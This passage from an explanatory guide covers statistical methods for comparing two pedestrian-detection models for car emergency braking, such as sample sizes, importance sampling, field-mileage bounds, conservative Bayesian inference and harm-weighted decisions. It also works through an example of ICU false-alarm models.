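3. **Run each encounter with clean and with degraded images.** *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs every altered route with an unaltered one at the same place, which shows how many failures the alteration causes. The mix of degraded conditions should follow the operational profile.
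4. **Fix the outcome and its unit in advance.** In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), a new method reduced collisions on 220 routes from 117 to 97, or by 17%. Per kilometre they fell by 31%, because the cars got further. For a brake, the natural unit is collisions per encounter, together with impact speeds and the number of unnecessary emergency stops.
5. **Calculate the number of runs from the expected collision rates.** Suppose A collides in 1.0% of encounters and B in 1.3%. If B fails wherever A does, about 2,600 paired encounters give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If their failures are unrelated, it takes about 20,000.
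6. **Analyse the pairs.** McNemar's test works for collisions as it does for frames, with several seeds on one route treated as a cluster.

Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics card to test a single detector in closed-loop simulation, but only about four minutes to compute the open-loop scores. It therefore makes sense to rescore the recordings first, then simulate only the kinds of encounter in which A and B differ.

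### When collisions are very rare

Real collision rates are much lower than 1%. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in a single time step between one in a billion and one in a million. With $n$ independent runs and a collision probability $p$, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ of the estimate. If the collision probability is one in a million, reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate takes 100 million runs.

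Importance sampling reduces this number. *Increasing Determinism of All-vs-all Orbital Evolution Simulators* (2025), which uses it for objects in orbit, describes the principle: sample dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correct for this with weights. If $p(u)$ is the real frequency of a situation $u$ and $q(u)$ its frequency in the simulation, the estimated collision probability is

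$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(u_i)}{q(u_i)},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose pedestrians step out very late in one encounter in 1,000, and A hits 5% of those pedestrians and nobody else. Its true collision rate is 5 in 100,000 encounters, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably show no collision or one. If the engineers make pedestrians step out late in half of the 10,000 runs, they can expect 250 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is still 5 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 6% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise.

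The method fails if the engineers are wrong about where the danger is. One collision in an ordinary encounter has a weight of almost 2 and adds 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, four times the previous total. If such collisions are rare, most simulations will miss them and give a rate that is too low. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states the formal condition that the sampling must cover every situation in which failure is possible. This matters especially in a comparison, because engineers who choose the dangerous situations by studying A's failures will find A's collisions and overlook B's. They should draw on the known weaknesses of both detectors and include some ordinary encounters.

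The weights also require the real frequency of each scenario. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that hand-picked scenarios can't give a crash rate, because nobody knows how often each one occurs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) notes that even a simulator with realistic everyday traffic may produce the wrong number of dangerous events, since recordings contain so few. It adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crash types matches accident records. Errors in the frequencies affect a comparison of A and B less than they affect an absolute crash rate, unless the two detectors fail in different situations.

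### When open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

Open-loop scores can mislead. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the error in predicting an expert driver's actions correlated only very weakly with driving quality in simulation. Picking the model with the lowest error gave the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons, while using a different open-loop measure did so in 10 of 12.

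In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight driving models on NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 12 were no more than three points apart on NAVSIM, and 3 of those ranked in the opposite order on Bench2Drive, while none of the 16 pairs with larger gaps did. The study combines results from different papers, so some differences in set-up may remain.

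The part of the NAVSIM score that measures collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. This doesn't show that the open-loop measure fails to predict collisions, because the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. *iPad* (2025) found that, among 20 saved versions of a model, those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. It suggests this is because recorded traffic doesn't react, so a test may count a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

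Closed-loop benchmarks also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The corrected score had a correlation of 0.06.

The strongest evidence for testing the whole system comes from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), which applied 72 kinds of camera and laser-scanner degradation to recordings and then tested degradations live in a Volkswagen on a public street. Some camera effects that looked mild on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide. For the laser scanner, worse detection on recordings only weakly predicted driving failures.

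Defenders of open-loop tests can reply that recordings contain real images, the results are repeatable, and Schreier's correlations are high. Both sides may be right about different systems. The camera model in the Volkswagen steered the car directly, so its errors could build on one another, whereas Schreier's detectors passed their results to a fixed planner. An emergency brake is closer to Schreier's setup, since it only slows the car while someone else steers. Open-loop scores are therefore probably more informative for A and B than for a model that steers, but they still leave out the tracker and the delay.

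A simulation of A and B is useful only if the detectors make the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and a simulator's fog may predict it no better. *Check Your Blind Spots* leaves two components out of its simulation because their developers had trained them on real images. *Sim2Val* (2025) shows how to test whether a simulation matches reality. It replayed the first two seconds of events from real test drives in a simulator, let the simulated car drive the next eight, and compared measures such as the distance to the nearest road user with those from the real drive.

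The carmaker can do the same with a dummy pedestrian on a test track, and should check each detector separately. If A's misses are the same in the simulator as on the track, but B has many misses only in the simulator, B's extra simulated collisions are more likely due to the simulator's images than to B itself.

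## Find out what field data can and cannot confirm

Road tests may not confirm a simulation's prediction that detector A will cause fewer collisions than detector B. Serious failures are so rare that the tests may record no collisions for either detector.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of a serious failure in each mile, independently of other miles. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

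$$e^{-pn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the rate of serious failures could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles after 10 million miles without one. The rule also works for encounters, so a brake that has handled 300 without a failure may still fail 1% of the time.

### How many miles a comparison takes

When events are rare and independent, the variance of their number equals the expected number. A rate $\lambda$ measured over $n$ miles therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the gap between two rates has to be 2.8 standard errors, as with the test clips, so each version has to drive

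$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}.$$

For 1.0 and 1.3 serious events per million miles, that is $7.84\times2.3/0.09$, or about 200 million miles per version.

| Events per million miles | Miles needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 24 million |
| 1.0 and 1.3 | 200 million |
| 0.01 and 0.013 | 20 billion |
| 100 and 130 | 2 million |

The last three rows each compare rates that differ by 30%, and each requires about 460 events in total. The safer the cars already are, the longer it takes to collect those events.

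If the invented detectors A and B miss 4% and 7% of encounters and run on separate cars, telling them apart takes about 900 encounters per detector, as calculated earlier. At one encounter every 100,000 miles, each detector would need about 90 million miles of driving.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Aviation faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered target failure probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours. For $10^{-9}$ on a one-hour mission, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. They also found that testing would still be excessive with models that extrapolate from the decline in a program's failure rate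 as its bugs are fixed.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Requirements of less than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour prompted that paper, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability* (2011). Their conclusion concerns what a test can prove, so it applies even to software that is good enough. Strong confidence in such a low rate has to come partly from evidence other than failure-free operation, such as evidence about the design or the development process.

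Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. RAND's figure for showing a 20% improvement is about 5 billion miles, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Over that distance, a fleet that really was 20% better would have only about an even chance of showing it, and an 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles.

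### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Fleets have since driven distances that once seemed impractical. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The published totals imply about three such crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. Even the top of that interval is about a seventh of the human rate. For crashes with any injury, the rates were 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, and the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.58 to 0.78.

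An outside comparison found a difference in the same direction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the official reports on crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies must report scrapes that human drivers never mention. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (interval 0.25 to 0.40). The judgement is subjective and the mileage comes from Waymo, but insurance claims also favour Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a 2026 paper on autonomous vehicle liability, summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90% fewer than for drivers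 of the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

The same data are far less informative about rare kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later, larger count has 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. There were no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.022.

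These fleets have weakened the old pessimism about confirming whether a driverless car is much safer than people on the same streets, but small improvements are still hard to confirm. If one version of Waymo's software had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and another had 30% more, telling them apart would take about 300 million miles of driving with each. The whole fleet had driven less than that by June 2026, using many versions of the software.

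### Combining earlier evidence with clean miles

Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows for other evidence, which Bayesian statistics can take into account. An assessor states their beliefs about the failure rate before the test (the prior) and updates them with the results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. When the test produces few or no failures, the details the assessor invented can determine the answer.

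Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a lower limit on the failure rate that any real car could achieve. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is at most $p$, the claim being assessed.

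After $n$ miles without a failure, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It puts the probability $\theta$ on the goal itself, the worst rate that still counts as meeting it. The remaining $1-\theta$ goes just above $p$, because of all the unacceptable rates that one is the most likely to survive the test. The confidence in the claim is then

$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-pn}}.$$

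In their example, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a hundred times lower. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets the goal. After 69 million miles without a death, a car at the goal would have had a 99% chance of such a record and a car just worse than human drivers a 47% chance. The confidence is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.99}{0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.47}\approx 0.95.$$

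That takes a quarter of the 275 million miles required by the classical calculation. With a prior confidence of only 10%, it takes 476 million miles. The two methods require the same distance when the prior confidence is about 49%.

The result therefore depends mostly on the 90%, which a carmaker has to justify, for example with a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives without a death. After one death, even one due to bad luck, the paper's formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, while the classical method requires 435 million. Under the least favourable prior, a car that met the goal would now be so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily as evidence that the car is unsafe.

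### Why a software update resets part of the evidence

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. A retrained detector might fix many old mistakes but introduce a new one that earlier testing could not have revealed.

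Restarting the mile count after every update would be wasteful if most of the car is the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second belief to their method, the confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the example above, suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If $\varphi$ is 100%, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

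The last figure is more than the old version needed. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. The least favourable prior assigns the whole 20% of doubt to a new version that narrowly fails to meet the goal. A carmaker with direct evidence about the new version should therefore use that as well. Waymo uses field data as a later check. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether each software release is ready, before the release has any record on the road.

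### Near misses and takeovers as substitutes

The required distance depends on the number of events, so engineers look for events that are more common than serious crashes. If near misses happen 100 times as often, and a safer version reduces them by the same proportion as serious crashes, 2 million miles can replace 200 million. It is difficult to show that both fall by the same proportion.

Comparing crashes of different severity gives some support for such substitutes. Waymo's reduction in crashes with any injury is 82%, and its reduction in serious ones is 95%, with an interval that starts at about 85%. A prediction based on the more common injuries would have had the right direction and slightly underestimated the size. Very minor events are less useful. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's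 cars ran into the vehicle ahead at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, but were hit from behind at a rate only 40% lower. A count of all rear-end crashes would therefore mostly measure how other people drive.

Near-miss counts may even rank two similar detectors in the wrong order. Suppose the engineers count every stop with less than a metre to spare as a near miss. At 14 metres per second, the car travels 1.4 metres during A's extra 100 milliseconds, so a stop with two metres to spare under B becomes a near miss under A. B's blind encounters may produce collisions with no near miss on record, because the car never brakes. A could therefore have more near misses than B but fewer collisions. Before using near misses as a substitute for collisions, the carmaker should check in simulation or on a test track that the ratio of near misses to collisions is about the same for both detectors.

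Takeovers, in which a safety driver takes control from the car, are also a problematic measure of safety, because a company can halve them by telling its drivers to be more patient, without making the car any safer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, modelled the trend in takeovers over 51 months of Waymo's tests. Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider forecasts from such models useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions.

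A takeover also prevents analysts from observing what would have happened without it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users would have reacted. This makes the takeover more informative, but the conclusion then depends on the simulation.

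### Why a quiet record says little about attacks

The rule of three depends on the number of trials, and a mile in which nobody attacks the car does not test its resistance to attack. If the carmaker knows of ten attempts to hide a pedestrian with a printed pattern, and all of them failed, the success rate of similar attempts could still be as high as 26%. With no known attempts, the record gives no bound, even after 200 million miles. The next attacker may also try something different. Evidence about attacks has to come from paying people to attack the system under a stated threat model.

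### Running one detector in the shadow of the other

In shadow running, one detector controls the brake while the other's outputs on the same camera images are recorded but not used. If B controls the brake and A runs in the shadow, the comparison is paired, as it is on the test clips. The images come from actual driving, so the operational profile is right for those cars.

If B misses every pedestrian that A misses, 250 shared encounters are enough. A shared fleet would have that many in 25 million miles, while two separate fleets would need 90 million miles each. Ten thousand cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would cover 25 million miles in three months. If the detectors' misses were unrelated, the shared fleet would also need 90 million miles.

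Shadow running also lets the engineers count how often each detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, because most road images contain no pedestrian. They couldn't do this with the carmaker's clips.

The log has to be detailed enough to use. Salako and Muhammad describe a system that records each decision with the software version, the driving conditions and the inputs needed to judge it later. Their invented log has 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If it recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell how many were dangerous. They show that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

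Reviewing only the disagreements saves labour, but it leaves out pedestrians whom both detectors miss. To estimate how often both miss a pedestrian, the engineers need another source, such as a laser scanner or a random sample of footage that people check.

The test is also open loop. Once B brakes, the car slows and the camera's view is no longer what it would have been under A. The engineers can compare the detectors directly up to that moment, but after it they have to simulate the drive under A. A's 100-millisecond delay doesn't affect the real car either, so they have to add it to the time of each of A's recorded detections.

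### Releasing a new version in stages

Developers can see what happens when A controls the brake only by releasing it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma for driverless cars, where deployment is the only way to resolve the remaining uncertainty, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. Developers can limit the harm in the meantime by releasing the new version to a few cars first, then to more as miles without incident accumulate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports an argument by Bishop and colleagues that some "confidence bootstrapping" of this kind is inevitable, and that conservative Bayesian inference can limit the risk taken at each stage.

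The rule of three shows why the stages should grow gradually. After one million miles without a serious event, the rate could still be three per million miles. At that rate, a second stage of one million miles would produce about three events, while an immediate release over 100 million miles would produce about 300.

If the carmaker assigns A and B to cars at random within each stage, differences in city, season and type of driver will tend to even out. But the comparison is no longer paired, and early stages can reveal only large differences. If each version drives 5 million miles and the better one has 1.0 serious events per million miles, the other's rate would have to be about 3.7 per million to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A staged release could therefore catch a serious fault in A before it reached every car, but it would not confirm or refute a 30% difference until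 the two versions had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

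## Decide whether the difference changes the choice

The carmaker has to install one of the two detectors, even if it isn't sure which is better. The standard rule is to estimate the expected harm of each option and choose the one with less. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with someone who has to rush home and has records showing that one bus route takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35. That person should take the faster route even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because there is no reason to prefer the slower one.

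Something does speak for detector B, which responds 100 milliseconds sooner. The comparison therefore has to include every way in which a detector can do harm. For the brake, the expected harm in a year is

$$H = N_{\text{deg}}\,m\,(1-r)\,h_{\text{miss}} + N\,d\,h_{\text{delay}} + F\,h_{\text{false}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{deg}}$ is the number of degraded encounters, $m$ the share of them that the detector misses entirely, and $r$ the share of those misses in which the driver prevents a collision. $N$ is the total number of encounters, $d$ the share that the detector's delay turns into collisions, and $F$ the number of unnecessary emergency stops. Each $h$ is the average harm per event. Misses in good conditions would add a fourth term, which matters only if the detectors differ there.

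### The break-even point for A and B

All the figures in this example are invented. The carmaker's fleet has 100,000 encounters a year, of which 10,000 are degraded. A misses 4% of the degraded encounters and B misses 7%, which is 400 misses for A and 700 for B. Each miss would lead to a collision if the driver didn't intervene, and drivers prevent 90% of these collisions. That leaves 40 with A and 70 with B, so choosing A over B would prevent 30 collisions a year.

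A's delay applies to all 100,000 encounters, in good conditions as well as bad. If the delay turns more than 0.03% of them (about one in 3,300) into collisions of equal harm, it causes more than 30 collisions, and B is the better choice.

The result changes greatly if A's lead consists only of scattered misses. If both detectors miss every frame in 4% of degraded encounters and the tracker needs only one detection in five frames, A prevents about one collision every 300 years, and almost any harm from the delay makes B better. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, scattered misses matter again. A then misses 9.7% of these encounters and B misses 13.7%, so A prevents 40 collisions and the break-even point rises to 0.04%.

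### When some collisions are worse than others

A car whose detector never detects the pedestrian may hit them at its full 50 km/h, while a collision that happens only because of A's delay occurs at 16 km/h or less. If a collision from a missed detection does $k$ times as much harm as one from the delay, the break-even point becomes $k \times 0.03\%$, or 0.3% when $k = 10$.

A's delay also makes some unavoidable collisions faster, and these may matter most. In the earlier braking calculation, the car had between 10 and 50 metres left when B's result arrived, spread evenly, and the delay caused a collision in 3.5% of encounters. If drivers prevent 90% of these too, 350 remain each year. Their impact energy averages a twentieth of a full-speed collision's, so by that measure they equal about 18 full-speed collisions, fewer than the 30 that A prevents. But in another 10% of encounters, the car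 has less than 14 metres left and hits the pedestrian with either detector. If drivers prevent 90% of those, 1,000 remain each year, and A's delay adds a tenth of the full-speed energy to each, equal to another 100 full-speed collisions. The delay therefore adds the equivalent of about 118 full-speed collisions a year, compared with the 30 that A prevents, so B is clearly better.

Energy is only a rough measure of injury, and real encounters usually leave more room. If fewer than about a quarter of encounters are this tight and the rest leave ample room, A is better. The carmaker can estimate that share from recorded distances and speeds.

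### What robustness costs in clean accuracy and false alarms

A more robust model may do worse on ordinary inputs, which are usually far more common. In the example, 90,000 encounters a year are not degraded. If A's rate of complete misses in these encounters were a third of a percentage point higher than B's, the extra misses would cause 30 more collisions a year and cancel A's whole advantage in degraded conditions.

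*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, shows how much clean accuracy models can lose when they are trained to resist attacks. Bunzel compared 186 such models with ordinary ones in four standard tests. The most robust model in each test trailed the best ordinary model of its year by 4 to 21 points of clean accuracy. The last column of the table gives the share of images that attackers would have to alter before the robust model made fewer errors overall. It is calculated from the other columns, assuming that the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong.

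| Test | Clean accuracy, most robust model | Clean accuracy, best ordinary model | Robust model under attack | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel | 93.6% | 99.5% | 75.3% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 95.5% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 96.1% | 44.8% | 32% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 91.0% | 62.1% | 16% |

Some of the gap comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap in the four tests was 3.5 to 17.5 points. About half of these matches are approximate, and the ordinary scores come from several sources with different training methods. The results also concern adversarial training, so they don't show how much accuracy A loses on clean clips in exchange for its corruption robustness. The carmaker has to measure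 that loss itself.

A buyer choosing between two robust models may not have to give up clean accuracy for robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists scores for robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images. Two of the models had the same clean accuracy, 75.3%, but scored 38.8% and 47.0% under attack. Another pair scored 53.1% and 53.6% under attack, but 79.1% and 75.0% on clean images. Choosing the second model in that pair would give up four points of clean accuracy for a half-point gain that is well within sampling error. Even if that gain were real, the choice would raise overall accuracy only if attackers altered at least about nine images in ten.

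False alarms also affect the choice. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 1,000 leads to a collision as harmful as the others, A loses its advantage once it causes 30,000 more such stops a year than B. The true rate may differ greatly between vehicles. An investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, into false braking by Daimler trucks lists 24 crashes among 347 reported incidents. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, on the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, lists one crash among 187. Drivers probably report frightening stops more often than harmless ones, so neither ratio is the risk per false stop.

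### Net benefit: an alarm in intensive care

Medicine has a standard way of weighing misses against false alarms, called net benefit. Vickers and colleagues define it as

$$\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}-w\,(1-\text{specificity})\,(1-\text{prevalence}).$$

Sensitivity is another name for recall, specificity is the share of false cases the model correctly rejects, and prevalence is the share of cases that are real. The weight $w$ is the harm of one false alarm relative to one miss. A doctor's willingness to act implies a value for $w$. For example, a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer accepts nine unnecessary ones, so $w$ is 1/9.

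Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm. Loose sensors, patients' movements and electrical interference can produce signals that look like it. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) describes models trained to silence the false alarms, using 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals, of which about 29% were real. One version also learned to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure with a simple physical model of the circulation, while another learned the reconstruction from data alone. Their sensitivities differ by 2.9 percentage points. The table converts the published rates into counts per 1,000 alarms and compares both versions with silencing no alarms.

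| Per 1,000 alarms | Physical model | Data alone | Silence nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Real alarms silenced, of 290 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| False alarms still sounding, of 710 | 114 | 88 | 710 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 2 false alarms | 0.217 | 0.222 | −0.065 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 5 false alarms | 0.251 | 0.248 | 0.148 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 50 false alarms | 0.272 | 0.264 | 0.276 |

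The more sensitive version, the physical model, keeps about eight more real alarms but lets through about 27 more false ones. It is better if missing a real alarm is worse than about 3.2 false alarms. The benchmark's score counts a miss as five false alarms, which favours the physical model. If a miss is worse than about 38 false alarms, a hospital should not silence any alarms.

Prevalence also changes the break-even points. *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* cites a false-alarm share of up to 88.8% in intensive care. If only 11.2% of alarms were real and the models' error rates stayed the same, the break-even point between the two versions would rise from 3.2 to about 10, so the less sensitive version would be better at a weight of five. According to the same paper, frequent false alarms make staff respond more slowly, so a false alarm can also harm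 the next patient who has a real one.

The difference between the versions is also uncertain. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports only 137 real alarms in the test set, so 2.9 points amount to four alarms, and the unpaired interval runs from about −3 to 9 points. At a weight of five, though, either version beats silencing no alarms by about 0.10, more than 30 times the difference between them. A hospital that accepts that weight has good reason to adopt one of the versions, but which one it chooses matters much less.

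This calculation needs a false-alarm rate measured under realistic noise, which is often missing. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* notes that few studies of heart monitors measure false alarms in healthy people going about their day.

Response time matters here, as it does for the brake. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a 2015 contest in which the winning programs silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of real ones. With 30 more seconds of signal, they silenced 80% of false alarms and 1% of real ones. Out of 100 real alarms, waiting keeps seven from being silenced but delays the 92 that would have sounded immediately. If a 30-second delay does less than about 7% of the harm of a missed alarm, waiting is better for those patients, before counting the extra false alarms.

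### Setting a margin from tolerable harm

Sometimes a buyer already prefers one model for its speed or price and only needs to know that it isn't much less safe. The buyer can check this with a non-inferiority test, using a margin fixed in advance. An equivalence test is stricter because the confidence interval must lie within the margin on both sides.

The margin should come from the harm it allows. If the carmaker would tolerate at most $T$ extra collisions a year from choosing B, the margin for entirely missed encounters is

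$$\Delta=\frac{T}{N_{\text{deg}}\,(1-r)}.$$

With $T=10$, this is 10/1,000, or one percentage point. If all 100,000 encounters were degraded, the same limit of ten collisions would correspond to only a tenth of a point. A habitual margin of two points would mean 20 extra collisions in the first case and 200 in the second.

Drug regulators have had to deal with margins set by habit. Antibiotic trials once followed a fixed schedule, which allowed a loss of 20 percentage points when the better drug worked in 70% to 79% of patients. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* says that no rule can cover all situations. Its draft replacement, the agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), also rejects feasible trial size as grounds for choosing a margin. A drug's other expected advantages don't justify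 a wider margin either. By that standard, the carmaker can't use B's speed to justify a wider margin for misses. It has to show the benefit of the speed separately, then weigh it against the misses.

The possible results for a margin of one point are as follows (the intervals are invented).

| Interval for B's extra missed encounters | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.7 points | B is equivalent to A |
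| −2.0 to 0.4 points | B is non-inferior and may be better |
| 0.2 to 0.8 points | B is worse, but by a tolerable amount |
| −0.5 to 3.5 points | Undecided |
| 1.5 to 4.5 points | B is worse by more than the carmaker tolerates |

In the third row, B is significantly worse and still passes.

A poor test makes a false pass more likely, because it makes the options look alike. If most clips are so easy that any detector succeeds, or so dark that none does, B will seem as good as A. For trials that compare two drugs, the European Medicines Agency recommends adding a placebo group where that is ethical, since a trial that can't distinguish an effective drug from a placebo can't show that two drugs are equally effective. The carmaker can include an old detector it knows is worse in its test for the same reason. If the test doesn't separate that detector from A, it can't show that B is good enough.

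### When the interval straddles the margin

If the result is undecided, the carmaker has several options, starting with more testing. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) separates two decisions that a significance test combines: which option to adopt now, which depends on the best estimate, and whether to gather more evidence, which depends on the uncertainty.

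Further testing is worth something only if its result could change the choice. Suppose the carmaker thinks it equally likely that A's lead comes from wholly missed encounters (30 collisions prevented) or from scattered misses (none), and that A's delay causes 10 collisions. A then prevents a net 20 collisions in the first case and causes 10 in the second. On average it prevents 5, so A is the better choice for now. With perfect knowledge, the carmaker would choose A in the first case and B in the second, preventing an average of 10. Knowing which case is true would therefore prevent 5 more collisions a year on average, which is the expected value of perfect information. A test that identifies the right case 80% of the time would prevent 2 more. If the delay caused 40 collisions, B would be better in both cases, and the test would be worth nothing for this choice, however wide the interval.

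Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated the value of more data for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, starting with data from 500 patients. If doctors treat patients whose risk exceeds 2%, perfect information would be worth the equivalent of correctly identifying about 1,000 more patients a year among 800,000 heart attacks in the US. A study of 1,000 more patients would provide the equivalent of about 800. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, further data would be worth nothing, because the model was already almost certain to be the best option.

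A buyer may not have enough data to answer some questions. Syed and Yasaei let their alarm model silence an alarm, keep it or defer it to a person, and required 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were real. In the worst of three runs on the test set, the model silenced 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 real ones. They estimate that they would need about 4,000 labelled alarms to meet the 5% limit reliably with their most detailed set of candidate rules, but they had 1,555. A 10% limit would require only about 800, but in their larger cross-validation the model silenced 690 of 4,323 real alarms under that limit, compared with 105 under the 5% limit.

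Adding a fallback may help more than choosing the better model. If a second sensor caught half of the pedestrians that B misses entirely, B's collisions in degraded conditions would fall from 70 to 35, fewer than A's 40 without the sensor. In the intensive-care study, replacing the arterial pressure signal with random noise lowered the model's score by 5.0 points, while removing the signal lowered it by only 1.3. A rule that switches off a noisy sensor could therefore recover up to 3.7 points, although this estimate comes from a single run and assumes that the rule detects the noise. Such rules need to be tested separately, because they may not help in practice. Syed and Yasaei trained their model to estimate how reliable its signals were, but using that estimate to decide which alarms to silence didn't improve the results.

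The buyer can also restrict use to conditions where the evidence is good. About 6% of the alarms in Syed and Yasaei's evaluation came without a usable pulse or pressure signal. Under the 5% limit, 7.5% of the silenced alarms in that group were real, compared with 2.9% when all signals were present. A hospital could let all alarms in that group sound. The carmaker could limit a car's automated cruising speed in heavy fog, which helps with either detector.

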